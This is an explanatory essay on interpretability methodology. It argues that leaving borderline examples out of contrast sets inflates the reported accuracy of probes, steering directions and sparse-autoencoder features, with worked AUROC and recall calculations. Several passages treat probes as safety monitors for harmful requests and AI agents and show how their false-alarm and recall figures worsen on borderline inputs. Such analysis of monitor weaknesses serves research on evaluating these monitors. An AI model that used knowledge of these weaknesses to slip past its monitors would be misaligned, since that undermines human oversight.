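# How leaving out borderline cases inflates claims about probes, steering and features in language models

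## Probes, steering, features and the contrast sets behind them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and interpretability is the field that studies what happens inside such networks. Many interpretability studies look for an internal signal of some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, whether the model knows anything about the person a question mentions, whether an answer is a lie, or whether a request is harmful. To find the signal, researchers build a contrast set, which consists of two opposed groups of examples, such as true statements and false ones. They run both groups through the model and compare the numbers it computes while processing them.

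Truth, knowledge, deception and harmfulness all have unclear cases. "Tomatoes are vegetables" is true in a kitchen and false in a botany class. A question about picking locks can come from a burglar or from someone who has lost a key. Contrast sets often include few or no borderline cases, because researchers filter them out or never write them. The published accuracy figures then describe performance on clear examples, but the conclusions are usually about truth or harmfulness in general.

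### Activations, probes and the difference in means

A model first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations in each layer. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. A token's vector after a given layer is called an activation, written h, and usually has thousands of entries. The model computes its next-token prediction only from the last token's activation at the last layer, so any information that affects the prediction must reach that activation. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can read and overwrite every activation.

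A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. Most probes are linear:

score = w·h + b

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and b is a constant. Training picks w and b so that examples from one group score high and those from the other score low. Many probes then use the logistic function to map the score to a value between 0 and 1, and an example counts as positive if that value exceeds a threshold. Because a text has many tokens, the probe also needs a rule for producing one score for the whole text, such as averaging the token scores or using only the last token.

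Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations they use. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that probes use six orders of magnitude less compute than a medium-sized language model doing the same monitoring. Their probes use activations from layer 31 of an 80-layer model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their work informed the probes now used to detect cyberattack requests in the public versions of Gemini, Google's main language model.

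There is an even simpler way to get a direction. Average the activations of the positive group, average those of the negative group, and subtract:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This is the difference-in-means direction. It can be used as a probe by setting w = v and b = −v·(μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2, which puts the boundary midway between the two projected class means. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) does this for medical statements.

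In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) give a reason to prefer the difference in means to logistic regression, the usual training method. Suppose the model stores truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the unrelated property because this separates the training examples better. The tilted weights classify the examples well but are a poor estimate of the truth direction. The difference in means avoids the tilt if the unrelated property varies independently of truth in the data.

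That condition often isn't met. The two groups in a contrast set may also differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary or answer format, and according to *AutoLexSteer* (2026) the direction may then encode those artifacts instead of the intended concept. Dropping borderline examples also generally changes both means, and therefore v, because the means are averages over the examples the researchers kept.

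### Steering and sparse features

To steer a model is to change its activations along a direction while it runs, and then to see whether its output changes. Adding the direction looks like this:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. To remove the direction, researchers project it out of the activation h by computing h′ = h − (h·u)u, where u is v scaled to length one. The result has no component along u. Researchers can also edit the model's weights so that no layer can write along u.

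Marks and Tegmark derived a truth direction from statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and scaled it so that adding it would move the average false statement to the average true one, as the probe measures it. Then they asked the model to label statements about Spanish vocabulary as true or false, and added the direction while the model processed the false ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, a difference-in-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85, and it scored 0.97 in the reverse experiment, which tried to make the model label true statements FALSE. Logistic regression on the same training data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

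Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply directions of another kind. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large stock of parts, using only a few at a time. In the version that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, use, the encoder computes a = JumpReLU(hW_enc + b_enc), where JumpReLU sets every value below a learned cutoff to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as ĥ = aW_dec + b_dec. Training minimises

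‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second counts the non-zero entries of a, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of a, together with its row of W_dec, is an SAE feature. The entry measures how strongly the feature is active on this input, and the row is a direction d that researchers can add to h like any other direction.

This training uses no labels. Researchers use the contrast set afterwards to decide what a feature represents. Ferrando and colleagues ran the model on the names of athletes, films, cities and songs that were either known or unknown to it, and discarded those in between. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown names that activated it from the share of known names that did. They called the features with the largest differences across all four types "known entity" and "unknown entity" features.

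### Two measures of separation

Researchers usually report how well a probe separates two groups as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The other common measure is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Researchers set the threshold so that only a small share of negatives, often 1%, score above it, then measure the share of positives that do.

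Both can be computed by hand for a made-up truth probe with ten clear statements, five true (T) and five false (F). The bottom row of the table adds two borderline statements, in brackets.

| Score | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear statements only | T | T | T | | T | | F | T | F | F | F | F |
| With two borderline ones | T | T | T | (F) | T | (T) | F | T | F | F | F | F |

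The five true and five false clear statements form 25 true-false pairs. The true statements at 12, 11, 10 and 8 score higher than all five false ones, which accounts for 20 pairs, and the true statement at 5 scores higher than four of them. AUROC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96. With only five false statements, a 1% false-positive rate allows no false positives, so the threshold must be above 6, the highest score of a false statement. Four of the five true statements clear it, so recall is 80%.

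We now add two borderline statements that a rater must mark true or false. The rater marks "Tomatoes are vegetables" true, and the probe scores it 7. The rater marks "Istanbul is in Asia" false (the city lies on two continents), and the probe scores it 9. The top three true statements outscore all six false ones, those at 8 and 7 outscore five each, and the one at 5 outscores four, so the probe ranks 32 of the 36 pairs correctly. The probe hasn't changed, but its AUROC drops to 0.89. The threshold must now be above 9, which leaves only three of the six true statements above it, so recall drops to 50%.

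How much the figures fall depends on where the probe places the new cases. If it had put the tomato at 9 and Istanbul at 7, AUROC would have fallen only to 34/36, about 0.94, and recall would have risen to five in six.

AUROC depends on which positives and negatives are in the sample, so even a balanced sample gives a high value if the cases are easy. It has a reputation for robustness because it does not depend on the ratio of positives to negatives. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) cites this as an advantage for comparing models with different error rates.

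On real data too, a monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many positives at a low false-alarm rate. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one test set but caught only 64% of positives at the threshold certified for 5% false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues' best type of probe averaged above 0.95 AUROC on their development data. At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. They measured both rates after dropping conversations with middling stakes.

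Recall at a low false-positive rate matters most when following up an alarm is costly, as *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) notes. Suppose a service handles a million conversations and one in a thousand is dangerous. A probe with 43% recall at a 1% false-positive rate flags 430 dangerous conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend their probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a more expensive model.

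### What researchers claim from these results

Studies of this kind make up to three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the two classes are separable inside the model, that a direction represents the concept, and that the direction causes the behaviour.

Separability is what a probe tests directly. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) defends the restriction to linear probes on the ground that a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that match no interpretable direction in the model. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, turn the claim into a formula. A feature is linearly represented at a given layer of a given model if some W and b satisfy

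E over x from D of ℓ(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

The formula means that the average loss ℓ between the probe's output and the correct label y(x), over inputs x drawn from a distribution D, stays within a tolerance ε. Leaving out borderline cases changes D, so a probe that meets the tolerance on the remaining examples may exceed it on the full range. For a monitor, the relevant D is the distribution of whatever people type. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test domain partly because harmful requests there closely resemble common and valuable requests from people defending their own systems.

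The second, stronger claim is that if a flat boundary separates true from false statements, the vector at right angles to it is the direction of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes this as the "truth direction" hypothesis. But the boundary may separate the examples by some other property. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that usable test sets contain only settled, unambiguous claims, for which being true coincides with being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. They had earlier tested truth probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that were more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. SAE features have a related problem because many different sparse decompositions can fit the same activations about equally well, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues observe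 in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). Low reconstruction error therefore does not show that a feature is the model's own unit of meaning.

People who want a truth direction generally want one that works for every kind of statement. Marks and Tegmark asked whether models have "a unified representation of truth that spans structurally and topically diverse data". They used simple, uncontroversial statements to separate that question from how much the models know, and they acknowledge that with such statements they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed". Herrmann and Levinstein make uniformity across subjects one of their four conditions for calling a representation a belief, because a uniform representation would let researchers read off what a model believes where nobody knows the right answer. They would like to know what models believe about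 Keynesian economics or free will, but they also say that a good accuracy test has to leave out claims about these subjects.

Testing whether a direction causes a model's behavior requires an intervention, usually steering. A property can be decodable along a direction that has little effect on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a word's category was linearly decodable in all four models tested, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions often had only weak control over the words it predicted. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe down into SAE features and found that the features best aligned with the probe need not be the ones driving the model's answers. A direction can also change a model's answers even when the corresponding probe is poor at detecting truth. Marks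 and Tegmark trained a probe to tell likely from unlikely text. It did worse than chance at detecting truth on some datasets, yet its difference-in-means direction scored 0.70 at making the 13-billion-parameter model label false Spanish translations as true, perhaps because true translations also tend to be likely text.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats decoding a feature, identifying its direction and using that direction to change behaviour as separate levels of claim. Papers often blur these levels. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. They attributed this more to the unsettled vocabulary of a young field than to unreliable findings.

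On their account, a successful intervention supports a claim about the prompts the researchers tried. But "This direction controls refusal" sounds like a claim about how the model works, and readers will expect it to hold for any new request, including those the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. An explanation of what determines the model's response would be most useful for those requests.

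## How borderline cases leave the data, and why researchers remove them

Researchers build a contrast set by writing or collecting examples, having people or a judge model label them, and often checking how the model under study responds to them. Borderline cases can drop out at each of these stages. The study's exclusion rule is the criterion that keeps them out, whether the researchers state it or build it into their method.

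### From the first draft to the final sample

When researchers write a dataset, they may never produce an unclear example. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction for sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is. They generated film reviews from a template with one blank for an adjective and one for a verb. They filled the blanks with either two positive words, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or two negative ones, such as "horrible" and "hated", so no review could be lukewarm. Marks and Tegmark made a similar choice when they used uncontroversial statements. Because the researchers delete nothing, there is no count of excluded cases, and readers can only infer the gap from the template.

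A training method can have the same effect. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, train a truth probe without labels. They answer each question both "Yes" and "No", and the probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. For a question with no clear answer, 0.5 for both might be the right output. That makes the first term zero but the second 0.25, while a confident guess in either direction makes both terms zero. Burns and colleagues need the second term because the probe could otherwise give 0.5 to everything. They limit the method to questions with a well-defined answer.

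When labelling data, researchers can score each item and remove those in the middle of the scale, as McKenzie and colleagues did with their 1–10 ratings of stakes. Every removed item has a score, so researchers can count the removals exactly, but they still have to report the count.

Researchers can also cut items on which annotators disagree. In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), Beigman Klebanov and Beigman named two language-processing studies that had removed such items from their test data. They added that many studies don't clearly specify how they handled disagreements; one mentions only a "consistency check". Readers of such studies can't tell whether the researchers dropped the hard items, discussed them or settled them by majority vote.

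Finally, researchers exclude examples based on the model's own behaviour. Tigges and colleagues tested their direction on real review phrases, but only on those that Pythia-1.4b classified correctly, which removed 17%. Ferrando and colleagues dropped names that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown to the model, and some steering studies select requests by how often the model refuses them. When researchers sample several answers per prompt, they may drop an item because the answers differ. They can easily count these exclusions because they have run the model on every item. But the exclusions differ between models, so scores for two models may come from different examples.

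### Neutral reviews

Probing studies inherited part of this habit from sentiment analysis, along with its datasets. One of these, IMDB, has 50,000 labelled film reviews. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) labelled reviews with a score of 4 or less out of 10 as negative and those with 7 or more as positive, so reviews with a 5 or a 6 appear in neither group. They give this rule in the notes to *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, but not the number of reviews it excluded. The dataset also has 50,000 unlabelled reviews covering all ratings, but the files omit the ratings, so readers can't tell which reviews scored 5 or 6.

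In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) had three people rate each phrase in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank on a slider, then sorted the ratings into five classes, with neutral in the middle. For their two-class test they dropped the neutral sentences, which cut the set from 11,855 sentences to 9,613, or by 19%. Their best model reached 85.4% accuracy on two classes and 45.7% on five. That gap does not measure the effect of dropping the neutral sentences, because guessing gets 50% right with two balanced classes and 20% with five, and the five-class task also requires telling "positive" from "very positive".

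*Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) describes a two-class set of Amazon reviews that counts one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive, leaving out three-star reviews. *Emotions are Subtle* (2021) treats three-star reviews as neutral. The two-class rule would remove 21% of its Amazon test reviews and 19% of its Yelp test reviews.

In *The importance of neutral examples for learning sentiment*, Koppel and Schler argued against leaving out neutral examples. A classifier trained only on positive and negative examples cannot classify neutral ones accurately. They also found that neutral training examples help a classifier tell positive from negative. A plausible reason is that neutral texts show which differences between positive and negative texts are unrelated to sentiment.

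The two-class versions nevertheless became standard in work on model internals. Burns and colleagues used IMDB and Amazon reviews among their ten datasets, with "Positive" and "Negative" in place of "Yes" and "No". Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested whether directions for emotions such as joy and anger carry information about sentiment. With neutral tweets excluded, their probes reached 88.7% and 90.7% accuracy on tweets in two sizes of Qwen2.5. They did use 12,810 neutral texts from another dataset, but to find patterns common in neutral writing and subtract them from the emotion directions.

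Tigges and colleagues examined the middle of their direction more directly by dividing its range of values into 20 equal bins, sampling 20 words or word pieces from each, and having GPT-4 label them. Neutral words filled a wide central region, with positive and negative words at the two ends. They report accuracies between 78% and 89% for the direction, depending on how they derived it, but they measured these on only the top and bottom 0.1% of values.

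### Kinds of borderline case

Exclusion rules usually treat all unclear items the same way, but items can be unclear for different reasons, and a researcher who wants to keep them has to handle each kind differently.

"The movie was not terrible" expresses an intermediate sentiment. As Socher and colleagues point out, the negation makes the film less bad without making it good. More careful labelling won't make the sentence clearly positive or negative, but a researcher can test whether a probe places it above "The movie was terrible" and below "The movie was good". Socher and colleagues used a similar test on negated negative sentences, counting a success when the negation made a model's output less negative. Their best model succeeded in 82% of cases.

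Harassment is a vague concept, and people who understand an insult can still disagree about whether it is harassment. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of hate speech in which giving annotators a definition did little to improve their agreement. For a contested comment, the useful label is the share of people who would call it harassment. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) defend keeping such disagreement in the data, an approach they call perspectivism.

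Some disagreements arise because a sentence has two meanings, and rewriting the sentence can resolve them. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) pairs ambiguous sentences with unambiguous rewrites to find directions that represent ambiguity. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) likewise treats ambiguous questions as a class for a probe to detect.

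A patient either has a small tumour or doesn't, even if radiologists often miss such tumours on scans. Such a case has a correct answer but an unreliable label, and the remedy is a better label from more annotators, a specialist or a later biopsy.

A model may have no information about where an obscure footballer was born, even if this is on public record. A statement about the birthplace can then be labeled correctly but give a truth probe little to detect. Researchers can keep such statements and report them separately from facts the model has learned, so that nobody mistakes the model's lack of information for a fault in the probe.

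A model might also refuse a request in four out of ten samples and answer it in the other six, even when people find the request clear. The natural label is the refusal rate, 0.4. If researchers draw only one sample, they will label the request "refused" or "answered" by chance.

An item can be unclear for more than one reason, and the usual exclusion rules don't distinguish between them. A three-star review may be lukewarm throughout, or it may combine strong praise with strong complaints. A split vote on a comment may come from a difference of opinion or from careless clicking.

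### The case for removing them

Researchers have good reasons to remove unclear items. If annotators cannot label an item reliably, a two-class test scores the probe against an unreliable answer. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman model this by assuming that all annotators agree on easy items and each flips a coin on hard ones. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 test items are hard and that a probe gets all the easy ones right. It will match about half of the random labels on the hard items and score around 90%, and no probe could score higher on average.

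Noisy labels also make algorithms harder to compare. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that if 125 of the 900 labels in a test set are random, chance alone could make two equally good algorithms differ by up to 35 correct answers. That is 3.9 percentage points, as large as many published improvements.

Testing only on items that annotators agree on reduces the noise but does not eliminate it, because annotators who guess on hard items sometimes choose the same label. Suppose two annotators agree on 900 items out of 1,000. If each guess is a coin flip, they agree on half of the hard items, so 100 disagreements imply roughly 100 more hard items among the agreements. At 95% confidence, up to 13.8% of the agreed items may be noise. With a third annotator, all three would probably agree on 850 items, with at most 7.7% noise. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman therefore recommend testing on agreed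 items and publishing an estimate of the remaining noise. They also want researchers to keep studying the hard items and add them to the test set once a better theory settles their labels.

Labeling errors can raise a classifier's score as well as lower it. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman discuss simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which annotators overused one category. A classifier that had learned the same bias matched their labels more often, so its measured accuracy was too high. Random errors usually made measured accuracy too low.

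In training, the main argument for clean data is cost. Suppose a share q of each group in a contrast set consists of borderline items with random labels, and let m be their mean activation. The difference in means becomes

v′ = [(1 − q)μ⁺ + qm] − [(1 − q)μ⁻ + qm] = (1 − q)v

On average, the borderline items make the difference vector shorter without changing its direction, but a shorter vector takes more examples to estimate with the same precision. If the spread within each group stays the same, a researcher needs 1/(1 − q)² times as many examples, or about 1.6 times as many when q is 20%.

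Directions derived from clean examples can also work surprisingly well on real text. Tigges and colleagues derived directions from their template reviews, which used a few dozen adjectives, then tested them on pairs of real review phrases with opposite sentiment. In each pair, they replaced one phrase's activation along the direction with the other's. Their best direction, which they had optimised to change the model's output, reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases. The difference-in-means direction did so in 17.4% and a random direction in 0.6%.

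The calculation above assumes that the labels of borderline items are random. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, doubt this, because annotators may have different biases on items that are hard to decide. If raters tend to call long borderline texts positive, for example, the direction will tilt towards length. Hard items may also cluster in one region of the data, which can cause a classifier to mislabel clear items nearby. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov show that for the voted perceptron, a popular way of training a linear classifier, this damage can persist however large the dataset becomes.

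### How much of the disagreement is noise

The defence is most convincing when disagreement comes from error. Gordon and colleagues tested this on a collection of 1.8 million online comments, for each of which four to ten people had judged whether it was toxic. The data include about 100,000 repeat ratings by the same person. Let p be the chance that an answer departs from the one the person would usually give. Two answers by the same person differ when exactly one of them departs, so the rate of self-disagreement is r = 2p(1 − p), which gives

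p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which puts p at about 18%. Gordon and colleagues used such estimates to remove the noise from each comment's votes, then scored classifiers against the remaining individual opinions instead of the majority label.

A classifier with a popular design from a public competition had an AUROC of 0.973 against majority labels but only 0.726 against individual opinions. A hypothetical oracle that always predicts the majority label scored just 0.734 against individual opinions, so disagreement among raters explains nearly all of the classifier's low score, and the defence holds to that extent.

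Most of the disagreement, however, came from people who held different opinions and stuck to them. The oracle's AUROC was 0.697 before Gordon and colleagues removed the estimated noise, and removing it closed only 12% of the gap to a perfect score. A second way of estimating the noise, which doesn't need repeat ratings, raised the AUROC to 0.806 and closed 36% of the gap. On either estimate, stable differences of opinion accounted for most of the gap. Gordon and colleagues object to filtering out contested items because those items will still turn up when the classifier is in use, and people will still disagree about them.

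The oracle's score is the highest possible for yes-or-no decisions. Gordon and colleagues chose such decisions because a platform must either remove a comment or leave it up. A probe that outputs a graded score could achieve a higher AUROC than the oracle by ranking comments by how many people find them toxic.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the concept. The oracle's accuracy was 99.7% for choosing which meaning of a word a sentence used, 91.1% for recognising objects in small images, and 62.6% for judging the credibility of news articles. Simple factual statements probably resemble word meanings in this respect, while harmful requests are likely to be closer to toxic comments.

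Poor agreement between annotators is also a weak excuse for a model's low score. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to challenge the common belief that a model cannot agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. If two annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they agree on 68% of two-class items (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that is always right agrees with each of them on 80%.

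### Filtering training data and filtering test data

In *Difficult Cases* (2014), Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, who also devised the coin-flip model, separated the effects of filtering at each stage. They had 20 annotators mark whether each newly introduced word in a text was related in meaning to an earlier word. Words with no such link counted as "new". An item was easy if at least 17 annotators agreed that it was related or at least 18 agreed that it was not, and 54% of the items met this standard. Another 38% were hard, with a majority of at least 60%. The remaining 8% were very hard, and they gave these random labels. They trained linear classifiers on different mixtures of easy, hard and very hard items and averaged the results over 25 random splits.

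| Training items | Accuracy on easy test items | Accuracy on hard test items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 76.1% | 65.0% |
| Hard | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Training only on easy items was a reasonable choice for this task. In 24 of 25 runs, a classifier trained only on hard items labeled every word as new. Adding hard items to the easy ones improved accuracy on hard test items by 1.1 points but reduced it on easy ones by 1.7.

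If the test had included only clear items, the published accuracy of the classifier trained on easy items would have been 78.1%, and readers would not have known that it fell to 64.3% on more than a third of the data. That lower figure is barely above the 62.6% scored by the classifier that labeled nearly everything "new".

The classifier was also partly at fault. It relied on two measures of how closely words are related, one from a dictionary-like database and one from newspaper text. In one text, "deck" meant an observation deck, but the database linked it to "buy" through the drug trade, where a deck is a packet of drugs and to buy someone is to bribe them. Most annotators saw no connection. The classifier could not check whether a rare meaning fitted the context, and this weakness showed on the hard items.

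Koppel and Schler, by contrast, found that neutral examples improve training. They treated those examples as neutral, whereas *Difficult Cases* put its hard items into one of two classes. Middle items may well help a classifier when they are labeled as such, but harm it when they are forced to one side.

The argument for clean test sets is sound for comparing algorithms fairly, but it does not justify using the score to predict how a monitor will perform on everything people type. Tigges and colleagues derived their direction from clear examples. They also removed neutral phrases and the model's mistakes from their test on real reviews, so their 53.5% applies to phrases that were clear to both the raters and the model.

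Someone who trains a probe on the two-class Treebank can still run it on neutral sentences, because Socher and colleagues released the 389 from the original test split with the rest of the data. The same check isn't possible with the labelled part of IMDB, because its creators left reviews with middle ratings out of both the training and test sets.

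## How much separability rises when the middle is removed

Once a dataset's middle cases are gone, nobody can measure how much removing them raised a probe's score, but a statistical model can show how large an increase to expect. In the model below, every label is correct, so none of the increase comes from removing label noise.

### A probe and a bell curve of grades

Give every example a grade G, the amount of the property it has, and let the grades follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Examples with G above 0 are positive and the rest are negative. The two classes are equally large, and grades near the boundary are the most common. The probe's score is

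S = ρG + √(1 − ρ²)·ε

where ε is standard normal noise unrelated to G, and ρ is the correlation between score and grade. A probe with ρ = 0 produces pure noise, and one with ρ = 1 reads the grade exactly.

The chance that a positive with grade G₁ outscores a negative with grade G₂ is

Φ(ρ(G₁ − G₂) / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. Averaging over all pairs gives

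AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π)·arcsin(ρ/√2)

This comes to 0.73 for a mediocre probe with ρ = 0.5 and 0.88 for a good one with ρ = 0.8.

Now suppose researchers keep only the 30% of examples with the highest grades and the 30% with the lowest, removing those with grades between −0.52 and 0.52. The same average over the remaining pairs rises to 0.82 for the mediocre probe and 0.97 for the good one. The table shows the results for this exclusion rule and two others. Its last two columns give the correlation r′ between score and grade among the examples kept.

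| Examples kept | AUROC, ρ = 0.5 | AUROC, ρ = 0.8 | r′, ρ = 0.5 | r′, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Outer 40% at each end | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Outer 30% at each end | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Outer 10% at each end | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Each column shows a single probe. The second row drops the middle fifth, about the share of sentences that Socher and colleagues removed as neutral, and this alone raises the good probe's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.93. In the last row, the mediocre probe scores 0.92, higher than the good probe's 0.88 on the full data. Two published AUROCs are therefore weak evidence of which probe is better unless the exclusion rules were similar.

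The correlations follow from

r′ = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

where u² is the variance of G among the examples kept. It is 1 for the full data and rises to 1.24, 1.61 and 3.25 in the next three rows. The noise keeps its variance of 1 − ρ², while the part of the score that comes from the grade grows from ρ² to ρ²u², so noise makes up a smaller share of what is left.

Accuracy also rises. With the threshold at zero, the good probe classifies 80% of all examples correctly, and 90% of those in the top and bottom 30%.

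How well these figures apply to a real dataset depends mainly on how its grades are distributed. If most examples have grades near either end of the scale, removing the few in the middle hardly changes the score. This pattern is more likely for simple factual statements than for requests to a chatbot.

### The effect on a threshold

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a ranking, and researchers who have only clear examples must set the threshold on those. If the top and bottom 30% count as the clear cases, a threshold of 0.67 on the good probe flags 1% of the clear negatives and 63% of the clear positives.

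In use, the monitor also receives the negatives with grades between −0.52 and 0, which make up 40% of the class. It flags 7.7% of these, so the false-positive rate over all negatives is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 7.7%, or about 3.7%. A team that had planned for 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests would get 37,000. Recall also falls, from 63% to 47%, because the probe catches only 22% of the borderline positives.

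If the team then raises the threshold to 1.03 to bring the false-positive rate back down to 1%, recall drops to 29%. That is less than half the recall measured on clear cases alone, while AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.88. Recall at a low false-positive rate falls more than AUROC because it depends on the few negatives with the highest scores, and most of those are borderline.

### Counting the pairs

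The normal model assumes a shape for the grades, but some of the argument needs no such assumption. AUROC is an average over pairs, so it splits into an average over kinds of pair. Let a be the share of each class that is clear. Then

AUROC = a²·A_cc + 2a(1 − a)·A_cb + (1 − a)²·A_bb

where A_cc is the AUROC for pairs of clear examples, A_cb for pairs with one clear and one borderline example, and A_bb for pairs of borderline ones.

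If 60% of each class is clear, the weights are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. Suppose a probe scores 0.98 on clear pairs, 0.85 on mixed ones and 0.60 on borderline ones. Its AUROC over everything is 0.353 + 0.408 + 0.096, or 0.86. A study that left out the borderline cases would publish 0.98, although that figure describes only about a third of the pairs. (For the good probe in the normal model, the three values are 0.969, 0.885 and 0.682, and they average to the 0.883 that the formula gave.)

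A reader who knows how many cases a study removed can use the split to put limits on the full AUROC, assuming the probe does no worse than chance on the missing pairs and no better than on the clear ones. If the AUROC on clear pairs is 0.98 and 60% of each class is clear, the full AUROC lies between 0.67 and 0.98. If 90% is clear, it lies between 0.89 and 0.98. Readers can't calculate these limits without the number of removed cases, so researchers have a practical reason to report it.

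Good probes also become hard to tell apart near the ceiling. In the normal model, a probe with ρ = 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.94 on the full data, compared with 0.88 for the one with ρ = 0.8. On the outer 30% at each end, the gap shrinks from 0.06 to less than 0.03, and on the outer 10% it is about 0.001, far too small to detect with a few hundred examples. A researcher comparing layers or training methods on such data could reasonably conclude that the choice makes no difference.

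### Extreme groups in psychology

Psychologists have argued for decades about extreme-groups designs, in which a researcher selects only people with high or low values of a graded variable, such as extraversion, and compares the two groups on something else. Alfred Binet used one in 1900, when he compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (Preacher, Rucker and colleagues, 2005) describes the design's advantages and drawbacks.

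The gain is statistical power, the chance of detecting a relationship that exists. For a fixed number of people measured, taking them from the ends multiplies the quantity that determines power by

√(1 + xh/p)

Here p is the share of the population taken from each end, x is the cutoff in standard deviations, and h is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. The expression under the root is the same u² as before. Taking 30% from each end makes it 1.61, so 100 people from the ends are worth about 161 people chosen at random. Preacher and colleagues confirmed the gain by simulating 10,000 samples for each of many combinations of sample size, correlation and cutoff, and found that it was largest for small samples.

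More extreme groups give more statistical power per person, but a given pool contains fewer such people. When comparing two group means from a pool of fixed size, power is highest with about 27% taken from each end. Fowler (1992), in *Using the extreme groups strategy when measures are not normally distributed*, found by simulation that roughly the same share is best for every distribution shape tried except a flat one.

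The design saves work when the first variable is easy to measure and the second is hard. A psychologist can give a questionnaire to a thousand students and invite only the highest and lowest scorers to the laboratory. In probing studies, the first variable is usually the harder one to measure, because rating an example takes a person or a judge model, while reading the activations takes one pass through the network. A researcher who has already rated every example saves very little work by leaving out the middle. Steering experiments are closer to the laboratory case, since each prompt may need many sampled answers, each of which has to be graded.

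Preacher and colleagues distinguish the extreme-groups design from what they call post hoc subgrouping, in which a researcher measures everyone and then deletes the middle. They strongly advise against post hoc subgrouping because it saves no money and usually lowers power. In the normal model, however, the loss of power is small. If the relationship is a straight line, each example contributes information about its slope in proportion to the square of the example's grade. The middle 40% of examples contribute only 3.5% of that information, but 64% of the pairs used to compute AUROC include at least one of them. Deleting them can therefore greatly change how well a direction appears to separate the classes, while hardly affecting the estimate of the direction itself.

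### What the ends can and cannot reveal

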